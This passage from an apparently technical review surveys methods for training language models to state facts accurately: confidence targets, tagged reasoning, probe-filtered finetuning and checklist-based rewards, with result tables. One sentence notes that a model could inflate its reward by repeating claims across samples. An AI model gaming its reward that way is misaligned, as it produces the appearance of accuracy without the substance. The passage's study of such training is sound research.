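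| Accuracy training | 65.9 / 0.676 | 90.2 / 0.669 |

On biographies, accuracy rose by 20 points, but AUROC fell slightly and calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. The researchers computed the untrained model's confidences from its token probabilities, which evidently separated true claims from false ones just as well as the trained model's confidences did.

Most of the accuracy gain came from confidence training, which uses pairs with identical claims and so teaches the model little about facts. Better confidences probably made the cut-off of 0.8 more effective. If so, part of the gain came from filtering, and filtering on the untrained model's confidences might have achieved some of it.

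Agreement could supply the confidence targets in the first two stages. If eight of ten samples place the chemist's birth in Gothenburg, the target would be 0.8, which is more precise than choosing from three fixed levels. In *Atomic Calibration*, counting supporting samples gave an AUROC of 0.83 on biographies for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.676 for CURE. The two studies checked different claims in different ways, so the gap may be partly an artefact, but agreement looks good enough to serve as a target. Using it in place of $z_k$ in the accuracy stage would be riskier, because the model could increase its reward by repeating the same claims across samples.

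### Marking doubtful steps in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer. Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, trains a model to tag the doubtful claims it considers in this text as unreliable and leave them out of its answer.

To make the training data, software runs VeriScore on each reasoning step and tags the step as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to keep what the reliable steps support and drop or soften the rest. Fine-tuning on the tagged reasoning and the new answers teaches the model to tag its reasoning and adjust its answer in one pass. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the new answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer.

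Smaller models had trouble judging their own steps, so their training included a second stage. In this stage, a small model writes its own tagged reasoning and answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a larger model that has already learned the method.

The table gives F1@K averaged over five test sets:

| Model | Untrained | Refuses whole questions | Rewarded for precision, detail and relevance | Tagged reasoning | With second stage |
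|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 | – |

Training Qwen3 8B to refuse whole questions cut its F1@K score from 65.6 to 30.2. A refusal scores zero under F1@K, so if the model scored as before on the questions it still answered, it must have refused about 54% of all questions.

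The tags seem to control the answer. Changing unreliable tags to reliable ones made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Fine-tuning Qwen3 14B on the rewritten answers without the tags raised its biography score from 43.5 to 48.1, while the full method raised it to 54.7. The full method also cut the time needed to write an answer by 21% to 37%, mostly because the answers were shorter.

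The tags could come from agreement between samples, since Hu and colleagues already score reasoning steps by how many other samples support them. GPT-5 would then rewrite the answer as before, but agreement would still have its usual weaknesses.

### Facts that the model doesn't know

A check against documents shows whether a claim is true but not whether the model knew it. Suppose a model guesses the birth years of 100 obscure people and gets 30 right. The check keeps the year in those 30 answers and removes it from the other 70. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the two groups, training on these answers teaches it to give a year for about 30 in every 100 such people, and only about nine of those years will be right. Agreement between sampled answers would be low for all 100 guesses, so a filter based on it would remove every year and teach the model to leave such years out.

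*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested a version of this problem on biographies, plot summaries and medical terms, varying the source of the training text and the method of filtering its claims. The text was either a reference document, mostly from Wikipedia, or ten samples from the model itself. One filter kept a claim if a checking model found that the reference document supported it. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the values the model computes internally while processing it.

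A language model then merged the surviving claims into training texts. If none survived, the text became a refusal. Because shorter answers tend to be more accurate, the researchers kept the same number of claims in every version, and they added a control that chose claims at random. The table gives the percentage of supported claims in biographies after training:

| Training text | Filter | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
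|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Model's own | Random choice | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own | Documents | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Training on Wikipedia gave worse results than training on the model's own filtered text, even though Wikipedia's claims were presumably all true. Filtering Wikipedia with the probe helped Mistral and Gemma, which suggests that the harm came from training on facts the models hadn't learned. For Llama 2, the probe rejected every Wikipedia claim.

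The probe also did better than the documents at filtering the models' own text, by 4 to 7 points on biographies, 6 to 8 on medical terms and 0 to 3 on plots. Yet the texts it produced were less accurate than those from the document filter. Among claims that only one filter kept, the probe's were usually shorter and less detailed. The extra accuracy may therefore come partly from teaching models to make safer statements.

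Random filtering alone produced about half of the gain for Mistral and Gemma and about a third for Llama 2, which means much of the benefit comes from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 13 under every kind of training, and Mistral refused 29% of prompts when trained with the probe. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average accuracy gives roughly 19 true claims per biography before training and 8 after, not counting refusals.

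These results partly support agreement labels, because they show that filtering training claims by the model's knowledge can work better than filtering them by truth alone. They don't show that agreement would work as well as a probe. The probe learned from claims that the document checker had labelled, on separate sets of 151 to 250 subjects for each topic, so it can learn to detect some falsehoods that the model repeats across samples, which agreement can't do.

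### Rewarding what the base model can already say

Filtering for claims that a model knows does not solve the problem of short answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address this by rewarding a model for including facts it knows as well as for avoiding errors. They determine what it knows from the base model, the version before any training to follow instructions.

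In a one-time step before training, the base model writes eight answers to each prompt at a high temperature, and software extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus repeats and unimportant ones, form a checklist for that prompt. A small reward model is trained on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true. Claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes are left out of both the checklist and the reward model's training data, so mentioning a minor prize that Wikipedia omits doesn't count as an error.

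During training, software compares each answer with the checklist. If $N_c$ items are consistent with the answer, $N_x$ contradict it and $N_m$ are missing from it, two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x}.$$

A third reward averages the reward model's scores over all the claims in the answer, so it also covers claims outside the checklist. Smaller terms reward good writing and the right format and penalise excessive length. Nothing has to be looked up during training.

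Suppose that Wikipedia gives 1933 as the chemist's birth year, and that the checklist contains this year along with her profession, birthplace and prize. The last column uses weights of 1/3 for recall and 2/3 for precision, which Li and colleagues used in a test of the checklist alone:

| Answer | Recall reward | Precision reward | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four details, year wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
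| Year left out | 0.75 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Year and prize left out | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| All four details, year right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total rises if the model leaves out the wrong year and falls if it leaves out the true prize. Stating a year raises the expected total only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of getting it right. An average agreement score would instead favour leaving out both.

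Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They report that it gave the best balance of precision and recall, while training with rewards based on FActScore raised precision but lowered recall. Training the base model directly worked better than fine-tuning it first. They attribute this to fine-tuning causing a model to lose some of its knowledge.

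The method samples the same model several times, as agreement methods do, but it doesn't count how often a claim appears. One mention in eight answers is enough if Wikipedia confirms the claim, so the chemist's prize can enter the checklist. A checklist based on agreement would need no documents, but it would leave out the prize and include any falsehood that most samples repeat. It would still make the model lose reward for dropping a well-supported claim, which a reward for average agreement would not do.

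### Checking while the model answers

None of these methods gives a model facts it lacks. *Only Say What You Know* also tested giving the model retrieved documents while it answers. On biographies, the F1@K of Qwen3 8B rose from 39.9 to 49.7 with the first stage of training, to 84.4 with retrieval alone, and to 86.5 with both. Adding the second stage of training raised the score with retrieval to 88.2.

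Retrieval mattered less on FAVA, a set of broader questions that need information from several sources. Retrieval alone raised the score from 71.2 to 73.2, the first stage of training alone raised it to 73.4, and the two together raised it to 76.4.
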